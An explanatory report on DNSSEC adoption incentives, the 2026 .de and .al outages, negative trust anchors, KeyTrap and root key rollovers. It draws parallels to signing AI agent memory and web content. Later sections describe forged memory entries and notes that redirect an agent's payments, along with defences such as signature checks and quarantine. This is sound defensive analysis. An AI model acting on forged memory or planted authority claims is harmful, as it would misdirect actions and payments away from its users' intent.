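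The Dutch "comply or explain" rule is a milder mandate: public bodies must adopt a listed standard or explain why they haven't. According to APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018), most domain names in the Dutch public and semi-public sector were signed, while banks had almost completely ignored DNSSEC. Banks have a lot to lose from forged addresses, so the level of risk alone doesn't predict who signs.

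Technical skill doesn't predict DNSSEC signing. In the CircleID sample from August 2026, the largest cloud companies had a signing rate of 20.4%, well below the 33.8% for governments outside the US mandate. Sports brands came last at 2.9%. According to the article, government agencies treat signing as routine maintenance, while cloud companies weigh it against other security projects. That explanation is plausible, but milder rules like the Dutch one could also have raised the government figure.

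### Providers that turn validation off

Internet providers receive no comparable payments for validating, and some have stopped. Besides Portugal and Romania, Huston's list of places where validation was being turned off includes the Norwegian provider Altibox, with 4% of users still covered, and South Africa's Telkom Internet, with 7%. Telenor, also in Norway, covered 98%, so customers in the same country looking up many of the same names had very different protection.

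Huston gives no reasons for the individual decisions, but says that some providers see no clear case for validation. Providers also have an incentive not to validate. When a website's signature breaks, a validating provider's customers lose access, while customers of a competitor that doesn't validate can still reach the site. The validating provider then gets the complaints, even though someone else made the mistake.

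A single operator's decision can also extend DNSSEC validation to many users at once. When KPN turned on validation for its broadband and mobile customers, it covered an estimated 30 to 40% of Dutch internet users.

### Why HTTPS spread

HTTPS was once in a similar position. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 certificates in use, when .com alone had 40 million names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Credit card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, but most other sites did not adopt it. By 2024, HTTPS accounted for more than 97% of web requests at one large hosting platform.

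Two changes improved the incentives in between. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates automatically, which removed most of the cost. Browser makers started labelling unencrypted pages as not secure, so a site that did nothing looked unsafe to visitors. Because both changes happened during the same years, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

HTTPS also had an advantage from the beginning because every major browser checks certificates. A site that installs one immediately protects nearly all its visitors and gets encryption as well. A DNSSEC signature protects a visitor only if the resolver's operator, a third party, has turned on validation. Supporters of automated DS updates present Let's Encrypt as their model, but automation would copy only half of what changed for HTTPS, since users still get no warning about an unsigned domain.

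### Is DNSSEC still worth deploying?

In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), Huston asked, to be provocative, whether the industry should give up on DNSSEC. His main argument is that HTTPS provides a more useful check. DNSSEC confirms that the user has the right address, but an attacker may still intercept the traffic sent there. HTTPS confirms that the server can prove it holds the name, and then the address hardly matters. An application usually cannot tell whether the resolver validated an answer, so it has to check the server anyway and gets no visible benefit from DNSSEC. Meanwhile, many other parties have to handle larger replies and extra lookups. Huston calls this a market failure because the burden and the benefits fall on different parties.

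DANE, a 2012 standard, would have given DNSSEC a larger role. It lets a domain owner publish a site's HTTPS key in the signed zone, which could replace the certificate authorities. Browser makers didn't adopt it. Hallam-Baker (2019), in *DNSSEC deployment incentives*, argued that free certificates had removed one of the remaining reasons to do so. Dukhovni (2019), in *DNSSEC deployment incentives*, saw better prospects in email, where mail servers can use DANE to authenticate each other. The Dutch registry later added a discount for DANE. A name must have DNSSEC to qualify, according to *SIDN Incentives*, a guide from the registrar Realtime Register.

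Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, agreed with Huston about the economics but also partly blamed the design. The original design team, which included Lewis, expected individual zones to sign first and the root last, but the opposite happened. The team also assumed that nobody could safely keep private keys on an online server, so all answers, including proofs that a name does not exist, had to be signed in advance, which made the protocol more complicated. Lewis wants the industry to treat low adoption as criticism of the design and to find out why operators who understand DNSSEC still decline it.

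Others think the criticism is out of date. Gutmann (2025), in *Against against DNS*, traced the case against DNSSEC to essays from 2007. A reply in the same discussion, also titled *Against against DNS*, argued that those objections made more sense before the root was signed in 2010. APNIC's article on automation likewise argues that the tools have improved greatly and that forged answers remain a threat.

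Huston's argument seems right about ordinary web browsing, but it has a weakness, which the essay acknowledges. An attacker who hijacks a domain can mislead an automated certificate authority. Authorities commonly confirm that an applicant controls a domain by looking up a record in the DNS. An attacker who forges the answer to that lookup can obtain a genuine certificate and pass the check that was supposed to make a wrong address harmless.

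### The certificate rule of 2026

The certificate industry has addressed this weakness. Since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required certificate authorities to validate DNSSEC, where a domain has it, when they confirm control of the domain and when they look up its CAA records, in which the owner lists the authorities that may issue certificates for it. No certificate authority voted against the rule, and Apple and Mozilla supported it.

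Low adoption helped the ballot, since its supporters pointed out that few domains have DNSSEC and most lookups would be unaffected. Applying the rule has still taken work. In January 2026, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC094v2* (2026) exempted checks made by email, which the industry was already phasing out, because enforcing DNSSEC across different mail services is complex. In September, CA/Browser Forum's *SC100* (2026) clarified and consolidated the DNSSEC requirements.

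Under the rule, certificate authorities now do some of the signature checking, so the benefit of signing a domain no longer depends entirely on other people's internet providers. Signing has also become riskier because, as Certera's *DNSSEC Validation for SSL Certificates* warns, an owner with broken DNSSEC can no longer get or renew a certificate. It is too early to tell whether the rule will persuade more owners to sign.

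### Finding agents through the DNS

AI agents could give operators another reason to sign. An agent on one company's platform can usually find others there through the platform's directory, but it has no standard way to find agents elsewhere. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) discusses proposals to use the DNS for this. One proposal, DNS-AID, gives each agent a domain name and publishes its address and abilities in DNS records. It requires DNSSEC and uses DANE to show which key belongs to the agent.

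Seethiraju and colleagues calculated that one DNS reply can hold an agent's details and the data needed to verify them. The agent's address, abilities and protocol take up 609 bytes, a DNSSEC signature of the larger common type adds 296, a hash of the agent's certificate adds 35, and other DNS fields add about 86. The total of about 1,026 bytes is below the recommended limit of 1,232. They based the sizes on existing web services and published software tools because data on deployed agents was scarce. They work for Verisign, which runs .com and has an interest in the DNS being used this way.

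Whether developers will accept the DNSSEC requirement is less certain. Huston reports that some people expect new services of this kind to encourage signing, while others think that depending on DNSSEC would hold the services back. The designers of a method for hiding which website a browser is visiting took care to show that it could work without DNSSEC. Agent directories have the advantage of starting with new names, which their owners could sign from the first day.

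### Who would sign for agents?

Signed web text and signed agent memory have no adoption figures comparable to DNSSEC's, so any forecast has to be based on the DNSSEC record. Ozment and Schechter's analysis is the most useful guide, although it predates AI agents.

Signed web content works only if publishers sign their pages, search indexes preserve the signatures, and agent makers check them. A publisher that signs today takes on the work but gains nothing until the other two groups act. Agent makers face the choice that Ozment and Schechter describe for email. An agent that rejects unsigned pages can't use most of the web, and one that accepts them lets an attacker avoid the check by leaving the signature out. A rule to check signatures "when present", like the certificate industry's, would not solve this problem, because an agent usually can't tell whether a page should be signed.

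The history of registrars suggests that signing by default would matter more than persuading individual authors. A large publishing platform could sign all its customers' pages, much as PCExtreme signed its customers' domains. The big agent makers could then encourage signing, for instance by preferring signed sources, as browser makers encouraged HTTPS. The comparison is imperfect, because a browser warning mostly hurts the site, while an agent that skips an unsigned page may leave its own user without an answer. The Dutch experience suggests that if platforms were rewarded just for having signatures, they would sign everything and spend little effort on managing keys or checking who wrote the text.

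Signed memory is much easier to adopt when one company runs the whole system. Ozment and Schechter attribute the success of SSH, a secure way to control remote computers, partly to organisations using it mainly on their own machines. Administrators could require it for everyone, and the organisation got nearly the full benefit at once. Similarly, a company that controls the software writing and reading its agent's memory can require a signature or tag on every entry without waiting for anyone else, and the company that bears the burden also gets the protection.

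That doesn't guarantee adoption. Tags alone stop only outsiders, so a company that already restricts access to its database may see little reason to add them. Many companies will also rent an agent from a vendor, in which case the vendor does the work while the customer gets the protection. Like the domain buyers Bakker describes, these customers may have no easy way to tell whether a vendor's software signs memory entries or checks the signatures when it retrieves the entries.

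## Incident reports: when valid services failed signature checks

Domain owners who decline to sign their domains often fear that a signing mistake will take their site offline. In 2026 such mistakes disrupted two whole national domains, Germany's .de on 5 May and Albania's .al on 3 July. In both cases the correct addresses were still available, and only users whose resolvers checked signatures got errors.

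### Three keys instead of one

DENIC runs the .de registry, which has about 17.9 million names according to *DNSSEC claims another registry victim* (Murphy, 2026). DENIC keeps the zone's private keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), protected devices that store keys and sign data with them. In April 2026 it switched to a new signing system that combined standard software with its own programs and used several HSMs in two data centres.

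DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) describes a failed routine replacement of the zone signing key. A program should have created one key pair and loaded it into all three HSMs. Because of a coding error, it created a different pair for each HSM and gave all three pairs the same identifying number, 33834. DENIC's software published only one of the three public keys in the zone, but all three HSMs signed records, so only about a third of the signatures matched the published key.

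DENIC had tested the system and outside auditors had reviewed it, but the test environment had only one HSM, and the error appeared only with more than one. Three tools monitoring the live zone's signatures detected the errors, but DENIC says the notifications "were not processed correctly", and nobody intervened in time.

A line-by-line review on the technical blog miek.nl (2026) criticizes DENIC for never explaining this failure, arguably the most important one. Because DENIC plans another audit, the review also raises the question of why the earlier one missed the fault. It points out that software can simulate extra HSMs for a test. DENIC's most concrete planned remedy is to validate part of the zone before publishing it.

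(The shared number puzzled other DNS operators, because software normally computes it from the key itself. In Sivaraman (2026), in *de DNSSEC issue root cause*, a reply to one such question quotes DENIC's explanation that this was no chance collision between keys. The miek.nl review wonders whether the program calculated the number once and reused it.)

DENIC's final report has no timeline, so the one below combines DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026), heise online's *DNS problems with .de domains* (2026), Cloudflare's account by Neuteboom and colleagues, and IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026), a log by a critic of DNSSEC.

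| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | DENIC publishes the new public key | heise online |
| 5 May, 19:39 | IANIX observes its first failed .de lookup | IANIX |
| 19:57 | The outage begins, by DENIC's account | DENIC |
| 22:08 | DENIC starts distributing a correct zone | DENIC |
| 22:17 | IANIX observes its last failed lookup | IANIX |
| 22:17 | Cloudflare suspends validation for .de | Neuteboom and colleagues |
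| 23:15 | DENIC has fully restored service | DENIC |

### Why unsigned names failed too

DENIC published its first public notice, *DNSSEC disruption affecting .de domains* (2026), at 21:28 UTC, nearly two hours after the first failures, and said that the outage affected all DNSSEC-signed .de domains. Unsigned names also failed. IANIX recorded failures for amazon.de and spiegel.de, neither of which uses DNSSEC, and DENIC later corrected its statement.

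A resolver accepts unsigned answers for these names only with signed proof from the .de zone that they have no DS record. The names failed because most of the signatures on those proofs were now invalid. Leaving a zone unsigned protects its owner from their own signing mistakes, but not from mistakes in the parent zone.

### Old answers and unchecked answers

Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, limited the damage by keeping some answers longer than usual. With a technique called serving stale, a resolver can go on using a cached record after its TTL expires if it fails to get a valid new one. Neuteboom and colleagues report that the rate of successful answers stayed fairly stable throughout the outage, whereas without these old records it would have dropped steadily from 19:30. (The error rate overstates the harm, because devices often retry a failed lookup three or more times.)

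Serving stale helps only with names that someone has already looked up through the same resolver, so visitors to less popular sites probably fared worse. The cached address may also be out of date. For a signed domain, though, the resolver verified the record when it first arrived, so the user keeps most of DNSSEC's protection.

Cloudflare's other measure gave up that protection by treating the broken signed zone as if it were unsigned. A resolver operator's instruction to do this is called a negative trust anchor. An early draft of the specification, IETF's *draft-livingood-negative-trust-anchors*, describes these exemptions as temporary and local, so each operator decides for its own users. Cloudflare's resolver had no built-in function for negative trust anchors at the time, so Cloudflare used an existing override rule that had the same effect.

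Neuteboom and colleagues defend the decision to suspend validation for .de, arguing that the fault was widespread, publicly confirmed and affected every validating resolver equally. Cloudflare's staff reasoned that nobody looking up a .de name at the time would prefer an error to an unchecked address. They accepted that forged answers for .de would go undetected until validation resumed, even for correctly signed domains. DENIC found no sign of an attack on its own systems.

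Cloudflare's override probably did little to shorten the outage. It took effect nine minutes after DENIC began distributing a correct zone, and IANIX saw its last failure in the same minute. DENIC needed another hour to restore everything, so the override could have saved at most about an hour. Some other operators acted sooner. The non-profit resolver operator Quad9 also suspended validation for .de, then restored it once the problem appeared to be over, according to Quad9's *DE ccTLD Issue Identified* (2026).

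### Albania: a registry nobody could reach

The .al outage began with a different mistake. A registry that replaces its key signing key has to coordinate the change with the root zone, which holds the matching DS record. Cloudflare (2026) reconstructs how that coordination failed on 3 July:

1. At about 14:15 UTC, Albania's communications authority, AKEP, published a new key and withdrew the old one. The root's DS record still pointed to the old key, so validation failed for everything under .al.
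2. At about 17:00, AKEP removed the new key without restoring the old one. The zone now had no keys at all, but the DS record still told resolvers to expect one.
3. By 17:15, Cloudflare had suspended validation for .al on 1.1.1.1.
4. At about 19:15, AKEP had the DS record removed from the root. Resolvers then stopped expecting signatures, and .al names worked again.

The affected sites included Albanian government services, banks and media. At 14:48, Dichelle (2026) reported in *Urgent*, a message to a DNS operators' mailing list, that the resolvers of Cloudflare, Google and Quad9 were all returning errors for a .al name. The name resolved normally with signature checking turned off. Dichelle asked readers to pass the report on to the registry.

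Cloudflare also tried to reach the registry, but the contact addresses were under .al and had stopped working. It got no reply in a chat room for DNS operators either. The override was useful in this case because it let Cloudflare's users resolve .al names about two hours before the registry fixed the problem.

That fix left .al unsigned, and it was still unsigned when Cloudflare published its account later in July. Because the chain of trust was broken at the root, a bank that had signed its .al domain correctly lost the protection those signatures gave its customers, and could not restore it without the registry.

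### A code that discloses the exemption

A resolver that suspends validation also stops setting the AD bit. Answers from domains without DNSSEC lack the bit too, so a user could not tell from the answer that the resolver had suspended validation. Cloudflare slightly overstates the problem when it writes that an answer under a negative trust anchor used to look identical to a validated one, since only the validated answer would have the AD bit set.

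Extended DNS Error (EDE) codes let a resolver attach an explanation to an answer or an error. During the .al outage, 1.1.1.1 used a new code, EDE 33, for the first time, to mark the affected answers as given while a negative trust anchor was in force. A lookup of google.al returned the correct address with EDE 33 and a second code indicating that .al's expected key was missing. This was a considerable improvement on the .de outage, when a bug made 1.1.1.1 report unreachable servers as the cause.

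*Disclosure of Negative Trust Anchors in DNS Responses* (Farrokhi, Abley and Neuteboom, 2026) defines EDE 33 and recommends that operators return it with every affected answer. An operator can add the name of the exempted zone and the time when the exemption should end. The code is only diagnostic, and software must not change how it processes an answer because of it. One reason for caution is that these codes are unsigned, so an attacker who can tamper with the connection between user and resolver could add or remove one unless that connection is encrypted or authenticated.

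### The case against exemptions

Quad9 used a negative trust anchor to exempt .de from DNSSEC validation, but it regards such exemptions as dangerous. In *DNSSEC NTAs*, Quad9 argues that they slow repairs. A domain that fails everywhere gets fixed, but if it still works through some resolvers, its operator may blame the resolvers that fail and do nothing.

Quad9 also describes a prisoner's dilemma. When a popular domain fails signature checks, a strict resolver looks faulty, and its users may switch to one that checks less. They seldom switch back, so they lose protection for every other domain too. Each resolver operator therefore has a reason to grant exemptions, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

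Quad9's *Negative Trust Anchors* sets three minimum conditions for an exemption: many customers complain, many would probably leave, and Quad9 believes the zone is faulty and not compromised. Only the last condition concerns the zone's security. Quad9 publishes its list of exemptions and, according to its policy statement, none added in the previous five years had lasted more than 24 hours.

Quad9 used to be less strict. The US government had required DNSSEC across .gov and .mil on a relatively short timetable, and when Quad9 launched in 2017, agencies were still making so many mistakes that it exempted both domains from validation. As a result, its users got no benefit from the signatures the mandate had produced. Better software and more experienced staff have since made such blanket exemptions unnecessary. After the .de outage, Quad9 also turned on validation at its last address without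 it, effective 15 June 2026.

### Is DNSSEC to blame?

Neuteboom and colleagues argue that the .de outage doesn't show that DNSSEC has failed. Any technology breaks for its users if somebody misconfigures it, they say, and people still use undersea cables even though sharks chew on exposed ones. They add that .de would also have gone down if its name servers had become unreachable.

Critics see these outages as part of a pattern. Murphy counts dozens of top-level domains that have had DNSSEC-related outages since the root adopted it in 2010, including Russia's .ru and Bangladesh's .bd in 2024. IANIX's *xn--mgbayh7gpa (Arabic Jordan) DNSSEC Outage* (2026) records that the signatures of Jordan's Arabic-script domain expired on 6 May, the day after the .de outage, and were still expired on 29 May. Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 resolver returned errors when IANIX tested the domain, so Cloudflare had evidently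 not exempted it at that point, and a small domain may wait much longer for help than Germany's did.

The comparison with unreachable servers is also weaker than it sounds. If .de's servers had gone down, everyone would eventually have lost access. In May the servers were working, and only people with validating resolvers had trouble, although validation normally gives them more protection than other users.

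But a list of outages covers only the harm DNSSEC has done. Forged answers and botched signatures produce the same general error, so an attack that DNSSEC stops usually goes unreported. The eth.limo hijacking is a rare exception, because the domain's owner investigated and published the result. Without a count of prevented attacks, nobody can use these reports to calculate whether DNSSEC does more harm than good. They are better evidence that when validation suddenly fails for an entire top-level domain, an operator's mistake is a much more likely cause than an attack. Resolver operators act on that assumption.

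### KeyTrap: when checking is the weak point

Validation can also cause an outage even when every legitimate signature is correct. In February 2024, researchers from ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, disclosed KeyTrap, a flaw in the DNSSEC standards that an attacker could use to overload validating resolvers.

A zone may publish several keys and several signatures for the same records, for instance while replacing a key. According to the vulnerability record from GCVE (2024), the standards implied that a resolver should try every combination. Three keys and three signatures need at most nine checks, but 50 of each would need up to 2,500. The KeyTrap attack, which DNS vendors called "the worst attack on DNS ever discovered", exploits this. A response with excessive numbers of keys and signatures could keep a resolver's processor too busy to answer other users, in the worst cases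 for up to 16 hours.

The flaw came from an attempt to prevent outages. *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (2024), the paper on KeyTrap, explains that DNSSEC's designers wanted validation to succeed even if some of a zone's keys were wrong or used an unsupported method. Resolvers therefore had to tolerate imperfect data, and an attacker could exploit that tolerance.

The researchers had told vendors about the flaw privately in November 2023, and the vendors released patches together. According to ISC's *BIND 9 Security Release and Multi-Vendor Vulnerability Handling, CVE-2023-50387 and CVE-2023-50868*, signature checking in BIND no longer holds up other requests, and an attack that gets past all the other limits can use only about half of the machine's processing capacity. The same change worked against a related flaw in the checking of NSEC3 proofs. An agent that verified signatures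 from arbitrary websites would presumably need similar limits and a rule for what to do when it reached them.

### When an agent's signature check fails

When a resolver rejects an address, the site doesn't load and the user knows something is wrong. But if an agent's software rejects a memory entry, the agent can carry on with the others, and the user may never learn that anything is missing. Suppose the missing entry told the agent never to call the production database directly. A cautious system should refuse an entry it can't verify, but here the refusal makes the agent more likely to do damage.

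Most of the published designs, including *SMSR* and Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage system, reject records that fail a signature check, even if the records are genuine. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested the same rule on 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. Software outside the model rejected all of them before the model ran. Leong says this tested whether the checks work as programmed, not how they would hold up against an attacker who adapts. The test also does not show how often such a system would reject genuine entries after a mistake like DENIC's.

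A similar mistake could easily happen in an agent's memory. If a faulty update gave each of a company's three signing servers its own key, but the software that reads the memory had only one of those keys, about two-thirds of the new entries would fail the check. The agent would seem forgetful, and staff might take a while to suspect the signatures.

Some designs give the model very little information about failures. In *PerMIT* (2026), the planning model can read the exact text of trusted memory entries only. Other replies come from a short fixed list. An empty search, a failure in the component that reads untrusted text and a request for an entry that doesn't exist all produce the same reply. This prevents an attacker from using the replies to pass information to the planning model, but the model also cannot tell a fault from an empty memory. Cloudflare, by contrast, used EDE 33 to tell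 users as much as possible. Software can combine the two approaches by reporting the details to a human operator and withholding them from the model.

Other proposals fall between refusing data that fails a check and continuing to use it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed memory format that would let software quarantine an entry with a broken provenance chain, give it a confidence score or keep it out of later sessions. Quarantine would help with a fault like DENIC's because genuine entries would still be there after the repair.

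The later version of Patil's RAGShield compares figures across sources and grades each figure as verified, unverified, disputed or suspicious. If one document gives a tax deduction of $15,500 and all the other sources give $15,000, the $15,500 figure counts as suspicious. An agent could use these grades to warn the user, but it could not tell from them whether a signature failed because of an attack or an accident, since they only measure agreement between sources.

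Deciding who may override a failed check is harder, and DNS operators have more experience with it than the designers of agent memory. In DNS, the resolver operator's staff decide, after looking for confirmation outside the failed system. For .de, they had DENIC's public notice and reports from other operators. A company whose private memory store suddenly fails its checks has no such evidence to help it distinguish a botched key change from an intruder's entries, which could produce the same errors.

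The model is poorly placed to make this decision. Leong points out that a model cannot tell from a memory entry's content whether a claim of authority in it is genuine, and the same applies to a claim that signature checks are temporarily out of order. A user can decide better, at least about a single action. Louck's design, for example, lets the user approve one exact action suggested in untrusted text.

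Cloudflare also risked less than an agent's operator might. HTTPS would usually still have protected a browser that received a forged .de address. If the purchasing agent accepted an unverified note with a new account number for Northgate, there might be no further check before the payment went out.

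## Records of key changes and revocations

The .de and .al outages both began when a registry replaced a key. Registries still have to replace keys, because a thief may copy one unnoticed and because, as APNIC points out, a key that stays in use longer gives an attacker more time to break it. DNS signatures last only days or weeks, and the zone's operator still has the records and can sign them all again with the new key. Photographs and agent memories have to last longer, and often nobody can sign them again.

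### Who can use the root key

The root has no parent zone to authenticate its key signing key, and anyone who could use the private half could make false keys appear valid anywhere in the DNS.

ICANN therefore keeps the private key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in the United States and lets no single person use it. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community who don't work for ICANN, and at least three of them must be present before staff can activate a module. About once a quarter, they meet for a ceremony that the public can watch online. ICANN's *Inside the Room* (2026) announced the 30 April 2026 ceremony, the 61st. IANA (2026) reports that outside auditors have found no exceptions in sixteen consecutive audits of the key.

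At each ceremony, the key signing key signs the sets of keys that the root will publish in the coming quarter. Only the signatures leave the module. Staff also prepare alternative signed sets in case they need to delay or reverse a change. Two commenters on ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) worried about how ICANN guards these spare sets, since somebody might replay an outdated one. ICANN answered that this was existing practice under established controls, and took the concern "under advisement".

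### How resolvers learn a new root key

In the automatic method, the old key introduces the new one. IANA gives the dates for the current change, which replaces a key named KSK-2017 with KSK-2024:

1. **Creation.** ICANN generated KSK-2024 on 26 April 2024.
2. **Publication.** On 11 January 2025, the new public key joined the root's DNSKEY records. KSK-2017 signed the whole set.
3. **Waiting.** A resolver that finds a new key in a validly signed set starts a timer. If the key is still there 30 days later, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors. For KSK-2024, this could happen from 10 February 2025.
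4. **Switch.** On 11 October 2026, KSK-2024 began signing the set and KSK-2017 stopped, although its public key stayed in the zone.
5. **Revocation.** On 11 January 2027, ICANN plans to publish KSK-2017 with a flag that marks it as revoked. Resolvers that follow the method will then stop trusting it immediately.
6. **Removal.** KSK-2017 should leave the zone on 22 March 2027.

The 30-day wait limits what a thief can do with a stolen root key. The thief could sign a key set that included a new key of their own and send it to a resolver, but the resolver would not trust the new key until the 30 days had passed. If a genuine key set without that key arrived in the meantime, the resolver would reset the timer. The thief could still forge answers with the stolen key, so the wait mainly makes it harder for the thief to keep control after ICANN revokes that key.

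ICANN also needs a replacement key that resolvers already trust. IANA now aims to change the key every three years and publish each successor about two years ahead, partly so that ICANN can switch early if necessary. But KSK-2017 remains a valid trust anchor only until January 2027, and the first phase of the next change isn't due until the second quarter. An up-to-date resolver will therefore trust only one root key for at least a few months.

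### The first change, a year late

KSK-2017 entered the root zone in July 2017, and ICANN planned to start signing with it that October but waited another year. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) attributes the delay to scarce and confusing reports from resolvers, which could use a new feature to tell the root servers which root keys they trusted. Some reports listed keys that the root had never used. Others contradicted each other, listing the new key at one time and only the old one at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

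ICANN postponed the switch to analyse the reports. Staff also contacted software developers who had forgotten to add the new key and operators whose resolvers seemed to lack it. The switch went ahead on 11 October 2018 and caused a few disruptions, which Wessels and Arends blame on poor preparation and configuration at the affected organisations. (Wessels works for Verisign and Arends for ICANN, the two organisations that carry out these changes.)

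Revoking the previous key, KSK-2010, in January 2019 went less smoothly. Resolvers' reports first suggested that they had stopped relying on it, but query traffic then gradually rose again. In July 2026, about 3.5% of the resolvers that send reports still listed KSK-2010. APNIC suspects that some operating system updates still include it. This is harmless unless someone steals the private key, in which case those resolvers would accept the thief's signatures.

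### The change of October 2026

ICANN had intended to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the key ceremonies in 2021, and normal meetings resumed only in 2022. ICANN generated a replacement, KSK-2023, in April 2023, but abandoned it because the hardware modules protecting it had reached the end of the manufacturer's support. ICANN then moved to another manufacturer's modules and generated KSK-2024. These delays extended KSK-2017's time as the signing key to exactly eight years.

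The new key, KSK-2024, spent 21 months in the root zone before it took over. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted it after about 500 days. APNIC's test with advertisements gave much less encouraging results. It found few users whose resolvers clearly trusted the key, and in April 2026 it found that 7% of users behind validating resolvers seemed to have resolvers that did not trust it. If that figure had been correct and had still held in October, the switch would have cut off more than 100 million people.

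Nobody reported anything on that scale. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned. It was also assessing reports that some systems had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, describes two cases from user forums. An administrator wrote that signed domains had stopped resolving on mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, and that emails had got stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever validation was on. Some failures could also appear late, because resolvers may cache the old key set for up to two days. On the morning after the switch, Google's public resolver was still returning a key set signed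 with KSK-2017.

Forum posts can't measure the total damage, and someone with a broken router may turn validation off without reporting it. But validating resolvers covered a larger share of internet users in November than in February, so there is no sign that large numbers of operators stopped validating.

### A new signature algorithm

KSK-2024 uses RSA signatures, like the keys before it. ICANN plans to move the root to ECDSA, which produces shorter signatures and has overtaken RSA in signed zones worldwide. The first phase should start in the second quarter of 2027, and Domain Brief expects the RSA key to go out of use in 2029.

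The root will need both RSA and ECDSA signatures during the change, because resolvers that don't yet trust the ECDSA key can use only RSA. Carrying both makes replies larger, and resolvers may have to repeat a query over a slower connection if the reply exceeds 1,232 bytes. To save space, ICANN will shorten the root's RSA zone signing key from 2,048 to 1,536 bits.

This was the most disputed part of the plan. Four of the twelve responses to ICANN's consultation pointed out that the key's strength would fall from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96 for roughly three years. Each lost bit halves the work of breaking the key, so an attack would become about 65,000 to 4 million times easier. ICANN replied that each zone signing key is exposed for only about 110 days, too short a time to break it with current capabilities. ICANN's security committee agreed but recommended an independent estimate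 of what an attack would cost, which ICANN's published list of next steps does not include.

Under the plan, the root will publish ECDSA signatures for a quarter before it publishes the ECDSA keys. If both appeared at once, a resolver could fetch the new keys while its cache still held records with only RSA signatures. A strict resolver might then treat the ECDSA signatures as missing and reject good records.

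After that, both key signing keys will remain in the zone for about two years. The committee asked why this would take so long when the automatic method needs only 30 days. ICANN explained that some resolvers have a fixed list of trusted keys, which changes only when an operator edits it or a vendor releases new software. The ASUS router seems to be one of them. ICANN also rejected ending the phase once enough resolvers reported trusting the new key, because these reports had proved unreliable after the 2019 revocation.

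ECDSA is no more resistant than RSA to a powerful quantum computer. APNIC considers this acceptable for most DNSSEC keys, which last a year or two at most, but warns that the root may need a quantum-resistant method sooner if its keys keep lasting eight years. The same concern applies to signed documents and memories that people want to check decades later.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon had to revoke camera certificates in 2025 with far less preparation. It had recently added content credentials to its Z6III camera, so that the camera could sign photographs as it took them. A photographer then found that the function for combining several exposures into one picture could include an image from another camera, and that the Z6III would sign the result as its own. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked all the certificates issued for the service.

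The cameras' keys were valid and had not been stolen, and the cameras signed what their own software produced, much as an agent signs its summary of a false web page. Revoking the certificates could not separate genuine photographs from manipulated ones, so owners who had used the feature properly also lost the value of their credentials, and they could not retake news pictures to replace them. Copies already online still contained the old signatures, and because C2PA makes checking for revocation optional, some verifiers could go on accepting them.

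A trusted time-stamp can limit this kind of loss after a theft by showing which signatures were made before it. It would not have helped Nikon's customers much, because the flaw had been present since the feature was introduced.

### Replacing a memory key

*SMSR* uses a single server key rather than a list of accepted keys, so each new key makes all earlier entries unusable. If the operator changes the key every 90 days and entries arrive at a steady rate, an entry stays usable for 45 days on average. With weekly changes, the average is three and a half days, too short to be of much use as long-term memory.

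Keeping the old HMAC key to check old entries would be riskier than leaving an old public key in the zone, as ICANN did with KSK-2017, because nobody can sign with a public key. Anyone who had the old HMAC key could still create valid tags, so the operator would have to protect it as carefully as the current one. The operator could instead check the old entries and tag them again with the new key, much as a zone operator re-signs a zone, but *SMSR* does not describe such a step.

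After a key is stolen, giving stored entries new tags would also validate any entries the thief had added. The recorded times would not expose these forgeries, because anyone with the key can tag an entry with a false time. *SMSR* recommends a signed audit log for finding and undoing bad writes, but does not explain how to verify older parts of that log after the key changes.

MemLineage uses public-key signatures, so in principle it could keep old entries without keeping old private keys. A registry on the host machine pairs each writer with a public key. The software rejects attempts to register the same writer twice, and replacing a writer's key requires a separate command. Ouyang and Hou added these rules after mistakes in early development. Without the rules, someone with partial control of the host could attach a different key to an existing writer's name.

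Their description of the command does not cover what happens to entries signed with the previous key. If the registry keeps only the newest key, those entries would all fail the signature check, and the writer's whole history would become unusable, as in *SMSR*. If it also keeps earlier keys, the old entries still pass, but the operator needs a way to mark a key as stolen, like the revocation flag in DNSSEC.

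Ouyang and Hou exclude stolen keys from their threat model, though some of MemLineage's records would be useful after a theft. An operator who had saved a log root before the theft could show which entries existed at that point. The operator could also follow the links between entries from a forged note to others that the agent had derived from it. Since the log keeps deleted entries, the operator could withdraw forgeries without destroying evidence. But if the thief had used the agent's key, honest and forged entries written after the theft would have equally valid signatures. The operator would then have much the same problem as Nikon, and might not know when the theft happened.

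Control of the registry matters more than control of any single key, because whoever can change the registry decides whose signatures count. Control of the equivalent lists in DNSSEC and C2PA is more divided. ICANN publishes the root key, but resolver operators and software vendors decide what their own systems trust. Operators of C2PA verifiers can also add to the C2PA trust list. In MemLineage, the host controls the registry, and Ouyang and Hou mention neither a waiting period nor a second person's approval in their account of key updates. A company can therefore replace a lost key immediately, but an intruder who takes over the host can add a false writer just as fast.
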